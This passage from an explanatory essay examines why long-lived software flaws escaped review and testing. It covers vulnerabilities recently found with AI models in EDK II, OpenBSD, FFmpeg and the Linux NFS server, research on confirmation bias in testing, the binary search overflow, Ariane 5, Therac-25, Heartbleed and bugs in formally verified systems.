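Carlini and colleagues date the marker to the 2003 commit that introduced the decoder, and the vulnerability to a 2010 refactoring, a reorganisation of code meant to leave its behaviour unchanged. A reviewer in 2003 could have called the marker inelegant, but could not have pointed to any harm. A reviewer in 2010 would normally have seen only the changed lines and a little of the surrounding code. To spot the flaw, they would have had to recall or look up how the decoder filled its table. The usual test of a refactoring is to decode a set of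 sample videos before and after the change and compare the results. If none of the samples has 65,536 slices, the results match. A reviewer of the 2010 change might still have found the flaw by following the data into older code, but reviewing one change at a time gives little reason to do so.

The flaw is better dated to the 2010 change, which makes it 16 years old, because the marker alone did no harm. A study that traced the faulty line to its origin would count from the earlier change and put the flaw's age at 23 years.

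### Denied locks in the Linux file server

The fourth flaw dates from 2003 and is older than the kernel's current version history. It was in the server for NFS, a protocol that lets a computer use files stored on another machine as if they were its own.

Before changing a shared file, a client can ask the server for a lock, which keeps others out. If another client already holds a lock, the server refuses and includes the holder's registered name in its reply. The holder chooses this name, which the protocol allows to be up to 1,024 bytes long. The server also keeps a copy of its last reply, in case the reply gets lost and the client repeats the request, but it reserved only 112 bytes for this copy. A refusal containing the longest permitted name takes 1,056 bytes, so the server wrote more than 900 bytes past the end of the reserved space. An attacker without a password could use this to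 read parts of the kernel's memory over the network.

According to a comment in the kernel's source code, the number 112 was an estimate based on the reply to a different request, the one that opens a file, which the comment described as "typically the largest". The comment listed the sizes of the parts of that reply: 4 bytes for the status, 8 for an identifier, 20 for information about changes, and so on up to 112. The sum is correct, and that reply is typically the largest. But the space had to hold the largest possible reply, and to work out that size, the programmer needed to go through every kind of reply and find the longest permitted value of each part.

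Unlike the OpenBSD flaw, this one contradicts a comment right next to the constant. The comment may have helped hide the flaw, since a reader who sees a careful calculation beside a constant has less reason to redo it. Triggering the overflow also takes two clients, one that holds a lock under a long name and another that requests the same lock, so a fuzzer that acts as a single client cannot trigger it.

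Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, found the flaw with Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models read and run programs. He used a short script and presented the task to the model as a puzzle from a hacking competition. In a talk described in *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, he said of remotely exploitable overflows in the kernel, "I have never found one of these in my life before," but with the models' help he now had several.

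### Had anybody looked?

Perhaps these flaws lasted so long because few people had read the code carefully. This explanation fits EDK II best. SecurityWeek's *Remotely Exploitable ‘PixieFail’ Flaws Found in Tianocore EDK II PXE Implementation* reports that Quarkslab found the nine earlier flaws in the package during a "cursory inspection". If a quick look turns up nine vulnerabilities, few people can have looked thoroughly before. The faulty loop is also short, and both of its errors are visible without any knowledge of the rest of the program. A reader who worked through it with a long message in mind would probably have found them. The four revisions and the audits count against this explanation, as does the fuzzing after 2024, when the package was certainly getting attention. But a maintainer can revise code without rereading the loop in the middle of it, and an audit of a large code base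 may spend very little time on a single driver. Neglect probably explains most of the 18 years, and the belief that messages would be short explains why the people who did examine the code missed the errors.

FFmpeg, by contrast, is among the most thoroughly tested programs in the world, and researchers have written entire papers about how to fuzz media libraries like it. Yet Carlini and colleagues conclude that every fuzzer and every human reviewer since 2010 had missed the flaw. Many fuzzers keep an input for further variation if it makes the program run lines that no earlier input reached. The sixty-thousandth slice in a frame runs the same lines as the fifth, so such a fuzzer gets no signal that it is getting closer to the flaw. Automated tools had run these lines many millions of times, but probably never with a slice number near the limit.

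OpenBSD's developers have audited their code systematically since 1996, so general neglect is not a plausible explanation for the flaw's survival. They may still have spent little time on the code that handles selective acknowledgements, but no public count of those hours exists. The flaw's structure suggests that it was hard to find, because it combines three facts that look harmless separately.

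The evidence for the Linux flaw is closer to an experiment. Carlini ran the same script with two older Claude models, released six and eight months earlier, and they found only a small fraction of the flaws the newer one had. The code and instructions were the same, so the difference came from the models' ability. In a similar but larger comparison, Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points, the places where outside data comes in. These were in roughly a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused crashes of the two mildest grades in at most about 275 cases, while Mythos Preview, the model that found the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws, did so in 595. Mythos Preview also took full control of the program in ten cases, and the other two never did.

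A slightly weaker model did clearly worse than a stronger one at finding the flaws, which suggests that they had not survived only because nobody had read the code. If that were the only reason, any competent reader, including the weaker model, should have found most of them. But the comparison did not test people, who might have found many of the same flaws in the same number of careful hours.

Thomas Ptacek described AI agents as roughly a superset of fuzzers and static analysers. He said they form hypotheses about the whole code base and trace how an outsider's input reaches the faulty line. Finding the OpenBSD and Linux flaws required this kind of analysis.

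### What the searches cost

A flaw can be expensive to find even if it looks easy once someone has explained it. Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 on about a thousand runs over OpenBSD, which found the crash in selective acknowledgement, their most serious result, and several dozen others. The run that found the crash cost less than $50, but they point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. They also spent about $10,000 on several hundred runs over FFmpeg, which found the slice-number flaw and a number of others in H.264 and in the decoders for newer formats.

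An average run over OpenBSD therefore cost about $20. If "several dozen" means 40, each result cost about $500, including the minor ones. Someone interested only in the most serious flaw would have to count the whole $20,000 as its price. That is far more than the cost of a single lucky run, but it is cheap for a flaw in an operating system that people had been auditing for decades. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, the same money would pay a human specialist for 100 hours, which is little time for an operating system and surely far less than OpenBSD's developers have spent on their code since 1998.

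Before the thousand runs, the researchers had a model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a vulnerability. They then gave each agent a different file to concentrate on, starting with the highest-rated ones, so the runs were not repeated attempts at the same flaw. Choosing the file was a large part of the search, so anybody who now hands a model the right file and asks it to find the flaw is setting a much easier task. A success would show that the model can recognise the error, but not that it would have found it among all the other files.

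The sums also leave out human labor. Anthropic hired security contractors to check reports by hand before they went to the developers of the affected programs. Of 198 reports they reviewed, the contractors matched the model's severity rating exactly in 89% and came within one grade of it in 98%. As of April 2026, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the searches had found. That left the finders with only a small number they could discuss. They chose the four flaws described here from that group, presumably because they made good stories, so the four are not a random sample.

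### Which causes are documented?

The faulty code, its dates and the fixes are documented, but there is little record of what earlier reviewers were thinking. When Carlini and colleagues write of the condition in OpenBSD that "you might think that one number can't be both", they are addressing their readers, not quoting a developer who had dismissed it. Anthropic's statement that reviewers tend to overlook very large error messages is a general remark made after the discovery. Neither statement is based on audit notes or interviews with the people who read the code. Both also come from a company that sells the models in question and benefits if the flaws were hard to find.

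For any flaw, one can name a belief that would have exposed it if someone had questioned it, because a flaw is by definition a place where the code differs from some expectation. This is true even of a flaw in a file that nobody had opened in twenty years. The belief explains the flaw's survival only if there is separate evidence that people held it and that it influenced what they checked. The Linux comment comes closest to such evidence, because it records the programmer's reasoning from before the discovery, and the number in the code follows from that reasoning. Even so, no one knows how many later reviewers read the comment and accepted it. In FFmpeg, the marker's purpose is plain from the code, but any account of what the reviewers of 2003 and 2010 were thinking is a reconstruction.

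| Flaw | Age | Checks it had passed | Belief that protected it | Evidence for the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDK II, network error messages | 18 years (16 in the IPv6 code) | Four revisions by maintainers, security audits, fuzzing projects | Error messages are short | Inferred after the discovery |
| OpenBSD, selective acknowledgement | 27 years | The project's own continuing audits; no record of who examined this part | No number can come before the hole and after the last acknowledged byte | Inferred from the code |
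| FFmpeg, H.264 slices | 16 years (the marker, 23) | Human review, fuzzing with millions of files | No slice ever has the number 65,535 | Purpose of the marker plain from the code; reviewers' reasoning inferred |
| Linux NFS server, denied locks | 23 years | Kernel code review and audits; no record of who examined this part | The reply to a request to open a file is the largest | Documented in a comment in the source code |

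## Why do tests tend to confirm what their authors believe?

Psychologists have long studied how people test their beliefs in the laboratory, though nobody recorded what the reviewers of OpenBSD or FFmpeg believed while they read the code. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fitted a simple rule. The rule, which he didn't tell them, was any three numbers in increasing order. To discover it, the students wrote down more sets of three numbers and their reasons for choosing them, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

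The numbers 2, 4, 6 suggest a narrower rule than Wason's, which was only that the numbers increase. One student tried 8, 10, 12; 14, 16, 18; 20, 22, 24; and 1, 3, 5. All four sets fitted, and she announced that the rule was to add two each time. She could have kept testing sets like these without finding her mistake, because every set that goes up by two also increases. A set such as 2, 4, 7 would have exposed it, since it breaks her rule but fits Wason's.

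Six of the 29 students got the rule right at their first announcement. They had tried eight sets on average, while the 22 who began with a wrong rule had tried fewer than four. Fifteen of those 22 had tried no set that conflicted with any reason they had given. After hearing that their rule was wrong, ten of the 22 got it right at the next attempt, but nine announced at least one more wrong rule. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. The student whose first rule was adding two each time then said that the middle number was the average of the other two, and next that neighbouring numbers differed by the same amount.

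Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs when a task does not look scientific. But he had designed his task so that confirming evidence alone would almost certainly mislead participants. It doesn't follow that relying on such evidence misleads people elsewhere.

### When positive tests are the better choice

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that the habit is often sensible. They named it the positive test strategy. A positive test examines a case that should have some property if the belief is true, and a negative test examines a case that should lack it. Either can refute the belief, with these probabilities:

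z⁺ = P(the case lacks the property | the belief says it has it)

z⁻ = P(the case has the property | the belief says it lacks it)

For Wason's task, suppose that each of the three numbers is a random whole number from 1 to 100. That gives a million possible sets, of which 161,700 are in increasing order. Only 96 go up by two, and all of these are increasing. For the belief "goes up by two", therefore,

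z⁺ = 0 / 96 = 0

z⁻ = (161,700 − 96) / (1,000,000 − 96) ≈ 0.16.

No number of positive tests can refute the belief, while five random negative tests have a 59% chance of doing so.

The result is very different when a belief is about the right size but partly wrong. In an invented example, a programmer thinks she knows which 10 of 1,000 customer records make a program crash. Ten records really do, and she is right about eight of them. If she tests one of her ten, the chance of refuting her belief is 2 in 10. If she tests one of the other 990, it is 2 in 990. She has made two mistakes of each kind, but those of the second kind are scattered over far more records. In general, if the belief covers the same share p of all cases as the property itself, then

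z⁺ / z⁻ = (1 − p) / p.

Positive tests are therefore more likely to refute such a belief whenever fewer than half of all cases have the property. Klayman and Ha think fewer than half usually do, because people mostly investigate uncommon things, such as a disease or a type of star. They also point out that advice to "seek disconfirmation" can mean either testing cases expected to lack the property or testing the cases most likely to prove the belief wrong. The two are the same in Wason's task but often differ elsewhere.

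The belief behind isLeapYear, that every fourth year is a leap year, is too broad, whereas the students' belief was too narrow. In each cycle of 400 years, 100 years are divisible by 4 and 97 of them are leap years, so 3% of positive tests would refute the belief (z⁺) and no negative tests would (z⁻). Testing 2023, a negative test, therefore cannot reveal the flaw. Testing 1900 can, and it is a positive test because the belief says that 1900 was a leap year. But the positive tests that come to mind are years like 2024. A programmer can thus miss a flaw by testing only cases that fit a belief that is too narrow, or only the ordinary cases of one that is too broad.

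Software also differs from diseases and stars in that a program usually works. If the property of interest is "gives the right answer", p is close to 1 and the formula favours negative tests. A tester can instead treat failure as the property and guess where it will occur. Klayman and Ha describe a 1980 version of Wason's task that led participants to make a similar change. The experimenters called increasing sets DAX and all others MED, instead of saying whether a set fit. Participants did much better, although they used even fewer negative tests than usual. They treated DAX and MED as two rules and looked for positive examples of both.

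### Experiments on software testers

A software tester usually starts from the belief that the program does what its specification describes. In two experiments reported in *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994), testers with varying expertise tended to try only the functions that the specification explicitly described. Greater expertise and fuller specifications only partly reduced this tendency. According to *Influence of confirmation biases of developers on software quality* (Calikli and Bener, 2013), these testers were four times as likely to choose a positive test as a negative one.

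Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994), in *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, found the same tendency in every condition they tried, whether or not the program contained errors. In a second study, they asked testers to think aloud and concluded that the testers drew their ideas about what to check from the specification. If the specification's author forgot a case, the tests will therefore probably miss it too.

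Time pressure might explain some of this, since a tester in a hurry may check the main functions and stop. In *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023) combined four experiments on the question. In the original experiment, in Oulu, Finland, 43 master's students, most with almost no testing experience, designed tests for a music player that recommends artists and plans trips to concerts. One group had 30 minutes and the other an hour.

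The researchers called a test consistent if it checked something stated in the specification, and inconsistent if it checked something the specification left open, such as what happens when the user changes location. They counted 18 possible consistent tests and 50 inconsistent ones, and gave each student the score

z = c/18 − i/50,

where c and i are the numbers of each kind that the student wrote. Someone with eight consistent tests and two inconsistent ones scores 0.44 − 0.04 = 0.40. A score of zero means equal coverage of both kinds. Every student scored above zero, even though their teachers had encouraged them in each lecture to think of inconsistent tests.

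A positive score need not be a mistake, because checking the stated functions is part of a tester's job and a sensible tester would do that first. A test that the program rejects letters in a telephone number also counts as consistent if the specification mentions that rule, although many people would call this a negative test. The score measures how closely students followed the specification, but not how many flaws they would have missed, because they never ran their tests.

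In Oulu the group with less time was not significantly more biased. The students with an hour wrote 197 usable tests, and an equal number of students with less time wrote 174. Of the 23 extra tests, 21 were consistent, so the students mostly used the additional time to write more tests of the usual kind. When Salman and colleagues pooled this experiment with three replications, however, time pressure did significantly increase the bias. More time may therefore help somewhat, although the results differed between sites for reasons the researchers could not identify.

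None of these experiments shows that the habit leads to flaws in real products. Calikli and Bener looked for such a link at a large European telecommunications company in *Preliminary analysis of the effects of confirmation bias on software defect density* (2010). They gave developers puzzles based on Wason's, including the number rule, and sorted the team into 124 groups according to who had worked on the same files. Puzzle scores accounted for 42% of the variation between groups in the share of files that had defects. They expected their model to explain only about a third of the variation in new data.

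In later work, Calikli and Bener used five datasets from two Turkish companies. Puzzle scores alone were about as good at predicting which parts of the software had defects as measurements of the code or of how often developers had changed it.

These figures are striking for number and logic puzzles, but they are correlations. Developers who reason poorly in general would do badly on the puzzles and write more faulty code, even if their choice of tests made no difference. Calikli and Bener also widened their definition of confirmation bias to include a lack of skill at making code fail. One developer could belong to many of the 124 groups, so the groups were not independent.

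*Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (Mohanani, Salman and colleagues, 2017) surveyed the literature up to 2016 and found 65 studies of cognitive biases, 47 of them based on primary data. Confirmation bias appeared in 23. The survey gave the empirical studies an average quality score of 84%, but this measures how well they reported their methods, not how sound the methods were. There is little evidence about the tests that professionals write. The experiments that examined the tests people actually wrote relied mostly on students with small programs and an hour or so to work, while Calikli and Bener studied professionals but measured their bias with puzzles. It is reasonable to believe that testers favour what the specification describes, but it is much less certain how strongly experienced teams do so over years of work on a large program, with users constantly reporting failures.

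AI models may have the same tendency. *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM* offers preliminary evidence that, when designing tests, ChatGPT-4.0 favoured specification-consistent ones. That model is several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

### The error in binary search

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle item, discarding the half that cannot contain the value, and repeating this with the remaining half. The program stores the first and last positions still under consideration as low and high, and calculates the middle as (low + high) / 2. Bloch (2006) explains in *Extra, Extra* that this calculation is wrong.

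In Java, the language of Bloch's version, an ordinary integer has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. A larger sum wraps round to a negative number, 4,294,967,296 below the true value. Suppose the search has narrowed to the positions between 1.2 billion and 1.8 billion. Then the calculation goes as follows:

1,200,000,000 + 1,800,000,000 = 3,000,000,000

3,000,000,000 − 4,294,967,296 = −1,294,967,296

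−1,294,967,296 / 2 = −647,483,648

The middle should be position 1,500,000,000. No list has a negative position, so a Java program stops with an error, and a C program may do anything. In a list of two billion items, the flaw affects the second step of every search for something in the upper half.

Jon Bentley had proved a version with this flaw correct, and then tested it, in *Programming Pearls*, a well-known 1986 programming book. Bloch wrote another version for Java's standard library, where the flaw stayed for about nine years until it broke somebody's program. Bentley had written that the line sets the middle to the average of the two positions, rounded down. The proof missed the flaw because this is true of whole numbers in mathematics, which have no upper limit, but not always of the machine's integers, which do. *A survey of binary search* notes that programmers have since debated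 whether the fault lies in the algorithm or in the integer type, but the program fails in either case.

Tests on small lists could not have found the flaw either. Positions in a list of n items run from 0 to n − 1, so low + high is never more than 2(n − 1). For a million items this is 1,999,998, less than a thousandth of the limit. The sum can exceed the limit only if the list has more than 2³⁰ items, or about 1.07 billion. Up to that size, the faulty program and a correct one calculate the same middle at every step of every search.

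Checking that the tests run every line would not help either, because a search in a list of four items already runs the faulty line. A programmer who tests small lists and concludes that the search works on all lists is assuming that a search that works on a thousand items also works on a billion. Bernot would have counted this assumption among the hypotheses of the test.

At four bytes per item, a list long enough to trigger the flaw takes up more than four gigabytes. Bloch writes that lists this large were inconceivable in the 1980s but common at Google and elsewhere by 2006. The belief that no list would be that long was true when Bentley wrote his book but later became false, even though nobody had changed the program.

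One fix is to calculate low + (high − low) / 2, which never exceeds high. Bloch also proposed a fix for C and C++, but it still added the two numbers in a way that the language standard leaves undefined when the sum is too large. A reader pointed this out, and Bloch changed it in February 2008, twenty months after he published an article about this same error.

### Copied answers and realistic inputs

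A test can confirm a belief even when its input is well chosen, if the expected answer comes from the program itself. Programmers often create tests by running a program, saving its output and comparing the output of later versions with it. If a programmer does this with the faulty isLeapYear for 1896, 1900 and 1904, the function returns true each time, and those three trues become the expected results. The test includes 1900, the year that exposes the flaw, but the function passes. Klayman and Ha's probabilities z⁺ and z⁻ are both zero for any flaw already in the program, whatever the inputs.

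Such a test can also keep the flaw from being fixed. If a colleague later adds the century rule, the function correctly returns false for 1900 and the test fails. The colleague may conclude that the change broke something and undo it. The same can happen if the programmer works out the expected answers by hand but believes that every fourth year is a leap year. Similarly, a model that answers an AI benchmark question correctly is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong.

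Fuzzing can still reflect people's assumptions, even though a machine picks the inputs. Completely random data rarely gets past a program's first checks, so people usually give a fuzzer valid examples to vary, or write a generator that produces inputs of the right form. Whoever writes a generator has to decide how long a list can be, how large a number can get and how many parts a file can have, and will normally choose modest limits to keep each run fast.

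Suppose a generator for isLeapYear picks years from 1950 to 2050, and the tester compares each answer with a reliable calendar. The only century year in that range is 2000, which the faulty function gets right, so even a million runs would not reveal the flaw. If the range were 1600 to 2999, ten of the 1,400 years would expose it, and 300 runs would have an 88% chance of finding it. The range, which somebody probably chose without much thought, matters much more here than the number of runs. Likewise, a generator for lists with a limit of 10,000 items would never trigger the error in binary search, and one that imitates ordinary videos would never produce the 65,536 slices needed to crash FFmpeg.

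### Is it rational to test typical cases?

Nobody can test everything, so it may seem best to focus limited testing on the inputs that users enter most often. A flaw that affects ordinary use harms far more people than one that appears only with a list of a billion items. The makers of a calendar program in 1990 would have gained almost nothing from checking the year 2100. Klayman and Ha's analysis gives this view some support, since they argue that people should consider which errors would harm them most.

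This is largely right for a program that faces only honest users with stable habits. But an attacker picks whatever input causes a failure, however rare it is in ordinary use. Ordinary use also changes, as it did for binary search, so tests that were sensible in 1986 may be poor ones twenty years later.

Testing only typical cases is rarely the best choice, even for protecting ordinary users. Suppose a program fails in 1% of typical uses. A hundred random typical tests have a 63% chance of revealing this. If ten of them are replaced with tests of very large, very small or otherwise odd inputs, the remaining ninety still have a 60% chance, and the ten may reach flaws that no typical test can.

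The budget also doesn't explain some of the evidence. In Oulu, six of the 21 students who had an hour stopped early, with most of the possible inconsistent tests still unwritten. And testing for the binary search error doesn't require a huge list. A programmer could move the calculation of the middle into its own function and call it with 1.2 billion and 1.8 billion, which would take almost no memory and far less than a second. But the programmer would first have to consider that positions might get that large.

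## Why do some components escape examination altogether?

A programmer who tests binary search with positions in the billions still relies on the compiler to translate the calculation faithfully, the processor to add correctly and the testing software to compare the right numbers. The programmer could check the compiler too, but only with other software, which also needs a processor to run on. Every check therefore depends on trusted components that it leaves unexamined, which in evaluations of AI models include the sandbox and the grader.

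Teams also divide the work, because examining everything together would take too long. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts that might interact badly. So one team examines part A, assuming part B works, and another team examines B. This works as long as the first team's assumptions about B match what the second team checked, but often nobody writes those assumptions down.

People usually have good reasons to trust a component at first. It may have worked for years, or somebody competent may have examined it. But those reasons apply to a specific use and setting. If somebody reuses the component elsewhere or removes a safeguard around it, people may keep trusting it even though the reasons no longer hold. Sometimes there was never a good reason, because everyone who relied on the component thought somebody else had examined it.

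### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to software carried over from Ariane 4.

The rocket had two identical inertial reference systems, units that measure its orientation and movement. Before launch, an alignment routine in each unit works out which way is down and which way is north. The routine is useless after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode. This let the launch team resume a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds without a new alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. The team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they didn't want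 to change software that had worked well.

The routine calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit format, which can hold nothing above 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables for which such a conversion could fail, and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That was true of this number on Ariane 4, but horizontal speed built up five times as fast on Ariane 5. If the number grew in proportion, a value that peaked at a third of the limit on Ariane 4 would have exceeded it on Ariane 5.

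About 30 seconds after lift-off, the conversion failed in the backup unit and, a fraction of a second later, in the active one. The alignment routine would have switched itself off about ten seconds later. Both units shut down, as their specification required. The engineers who wrote it had random hardware faults in mind, and a second unit is excellent protection against those. If each unit fails independently in one flight out of 1,000, both fail in one out of a million. But a spare with the same software gives no protection against an error in that software. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

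The original reasoning was weaker than it looked. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and concluded that nobody had fully understood which values this one could take after lift-off. The engineers were therefore right about Ariane 4 without knowing exactly why, and each successful flight gave them less reason to find out. The source code didn't explain why the conversion was unprotected, so an outside reviewer had little chance of noticing the assumption.

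Ariane 5's engineers had two good opportunities to find the flaw in tests. The first was in the tests of the inertial unit on its own. These were rigorous, but they didn't include Ariane 5's trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave it out of the unit's specification. The second was in simulations of complete flights. Engineers ran many of these with much of the real equipment, but used software that imitated the inertial units. They had planned to include the real units but changed their minds in 1992, partly because they thought the separate tests had fully qualified the units, and partly for technical reasons, such as the precision of the simulated signals.

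The Board accepted these reasons as technically valid, but considered it risky to assume that separate tests or earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the units. The imitation didn't contain the faulty conversion, so no number of simulated flights would have revealed it. After the accident, investigators ran the real software with the real trajectory and reproduced the failure. The Board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it receives. It also wanted reviewers to judge the substance of arguments instead of checking that someone had done a verification.

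### Therac-25

A flaw can also do no harm for years because another part of the system blocks its effects. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. In a presentation of that paper under the same title, Feitelson attributes the accidents to race conditions in how the software read the operator's input.

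Earlier machines from the Therac-25's manufacturer, AECL, had hardware interlocks, which physically prevent the beam from firing when the settings are unsafe. Leveson writes in *Safeware* that AECL decided not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 because the computer could monitor the machine. AECL also reused software from the earlier machines. After the Therac-25 accidents, a flaw related to one of them turned up in the older Therac-20, where the interlocks had kept the flaw from hurting anyone.

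AECL could therefore infer little about the Therac-20's software alone from the machine's good record, which reflected the software and interlocks together. If a software fault sets a dangerous dose in 1 treatment out of 10,000, and the interlocks independently fail to stop it 1 time in 1,000, patients receive an overdose in 1 treatment out of 10 million. The machine may well be retired before it has an accident. Without the interlocks, the same software would cause an overdose in 1 treatment out of 10,000.

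AECL's first risk assessment for the Therac-25 left out the software. According to Leveson, the company's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the machine used routines from the Therac-20, so he had no reason to ask whether their record still applied. Thirty years later, in *The Therac-25*, Leveson adds that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. Such a backup may have the same weakness it is supposed to protect against.

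### Heartbleed

In December 2011 a volunteer added a feature called the heartbeat to the encryption library OpenSSL. The heartbeat keeps a connection open. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. The code did not check whether the stated length was true. According to Communications of the ACM, an attacker could send an almost empty message, claim that it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of whatever lay next to it in the server's memory. This could include passwords and the private keys that protect a website's connections. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites an estimate that the flaw, known as Heartbleed, exposed 24 to 55% of popular encrypted websites.

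Heartbleed was about 2.3 years old when OpenSSL disclosed it in April 2014. Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL last about seven years on average, so Heartbleed's age needs no special explanation. It is more surprising that so much of the internet relied on code that so few people had examined.

Many people took wide use as evidence of wide review. Scientific American's *Heartbleed Shows Government Must Lead on Internet Security* quotes a famous saying by the open-source advocate Eric Raymond, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." *Open Source Quality Challenge Redux* (2014), written two days after Heartbleed was disclosed, quotes a claim that the many people working on open-source encryption had kept basic errors out, and responds that what matters is whether people really look. Several network equipment makers had built OpenSSL into their products, and Mamoon Yunus, the head of a security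 company, says in CIO's *Why open source software isn't as secure as you think* that they assumed other people were examining the code.

Such an assumption can be reasonable for each company and still leave the code unexamined. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that n companies use a library, an audit costs c, and each company loses b if nobody carries one out. They decide independently, and each skips the audit with probability q. A company has no reason to prefer either choice when the cost of an audit equals its expected loss without one:

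b × qⁿ⁻¹ = c.

The probability that nobody audits the library is then

qⁿ = (c/b)ⁿᐟ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾.

In this model, the more companies use a component, the less likely it is that any of them has audited it. If an audit costs a tenth of the possible loss, the probability that nobody has audited the component is 1% with two companies, 8% with ten and almost 10% with a thousand.

Like EDK II's network package after 2023, OpenSSL had far more users than people responsible for it, though accounts of who maintained it differ. The Register (2014) reported a core team of four volunteers. Steve Marquess, who raised money for the project, wrote in April 2014 that only one team member, Stephen Henson, had no conventional full-time job elsewhere. A CNN report copied to the BreachExchange mailing list gives Marquess's estimate that everyone's combined work amounted to perhaps two full-time positions. Walden counts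 two main developers and no full-time ones. Much of the disagreement probably comes from what "full-time" means, since Henson had no other regular job but lived largely on contract work for OpenSSL's customers. Donations came to about $2,000 a year, and with few exceptions the contracts paid for particular features, not code review.

It is less clear how many others had read the code. Schneier (2014) writes in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* that nobody took the time to review it after its release. Marquess points out that the OpenSSL team had reviewed the change, and that security researchers had gone through the library "with a fine tooth comb", as their papers and advisories showed. But that doesn't mean that any of those researchers had read the heartbeat code, which was only two years old.

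Walden's figures suggest that the library as a whole had been examined too little. People reported about 4 vulnerabilities a year in OpenSSL before Heartbleed and about 30 a year from 2014 to 2016. Of the 91 reported in those three years, only five were in code written after Heartbleed, so the other 86 were already there while companies were relying on the library. The project's records also mention fixes prompted by Coverity, a static analysis program, but none between January 2009 and May 2014. Heartbleed was introduced and fixed during that gap, though such tools have difficulty finding flaws of this kind.

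OpenSSL's developers had also bypassed a safeguard by having the library manage its own memory, which made it faster on some systems. According to Datamation, Theo de Raadt, the founder of OpenBSD, complained that a standard memory allocator already had protection against leaks like Heartbleed.

### What a proof still takes on trust

Anyone who relies on a formal proof has to trust the software and hardware on which the program runs, as well as the specification and the proof checker. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for flaws in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. All three keep copies of data on several servers, and the copies must stay consistent even when messages get lost or a server crashes. The rules that the servers follow to achieve this, called protocols,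 are notoriously hard to program correctly.

Fonseca and colleagues found 16 flaws. None was in the proved protocols, although they spent more than eight months searching for flaws there too.

| Where the flaws were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old saved data before it had safely written the new data, so a crash in between could lose both |
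| Specifications | 2 | A check in a Chapar example program tested a condition that was always true at that point |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the proving software crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that the program had passed |

Most of these flaws came from a false assumption about a neighbouring part. Verdi's developers, for example, assumed that a client's request arrives in one piece, but the network may deliver it in several. One crash even happened in code generated from the proved part of Verdi, when a function ran out of memory after a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover memory use, just as Bentley's proof of binary search did not cover the limit on the size of integers.

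IronFleet's specification didn't require a server to carry out each request exactly once. The program did so anyway, but it still passed verification after Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this feature. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a flaw. Either way, a programmer who assumed that the proof covered exactly-once execution would have been mistaken.

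A proved component can violate its specification only if the code contains an error and the specification or tools contain a matching error that hides it. Such a match is normally unlikely, but a build tool that reports success after the prover has crashed hides every error in the code.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) provides a more direct comparison. A compiler translates a program into instructions for the processor. Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers.

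One of the 11 was CompCert, whose central stages, including the optimisations, came with a formal proof. Yang and colleagues found six errors in an unproved early stage that made it silently produce wrong programs. In one, a compiled program treated −1 as greater than a value that could only be 0 or 1. They also found two cases in which CompCert generated numbers such as −44,432 for a field that cannot hold anything below −32,768. The description of the processor used in the proof left out this limit, which is the lower end of the same 16-bit range that Ariane 5's software exceeded. CompCert's developers had assumed that the assembler, the next program in the chain, would reject such numbers, and in this instance it did.

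The researchers designed Csmith mainly to test a compiler's middle stages. Of the 79 bugs they reported in GCC, a widely used compiler, 49 were in those stages. They found none there in CompCert. After CompCert's developers fixed the early errors, partly by extending the proof to more of the compiler, Csmith ran for about six years of processor time without finding another program that CompCert compiled incorrectly. No other compiler in the study achieved this.

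A proof about a design gives even less assurance about code that programmers then write by hand. Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, makes this point about Raft, the protocol Verdi uses. Raft has a formal specification, but other programs that use the protocol are only as reliable as their programmers' assumptions.

### Compilers and back doors

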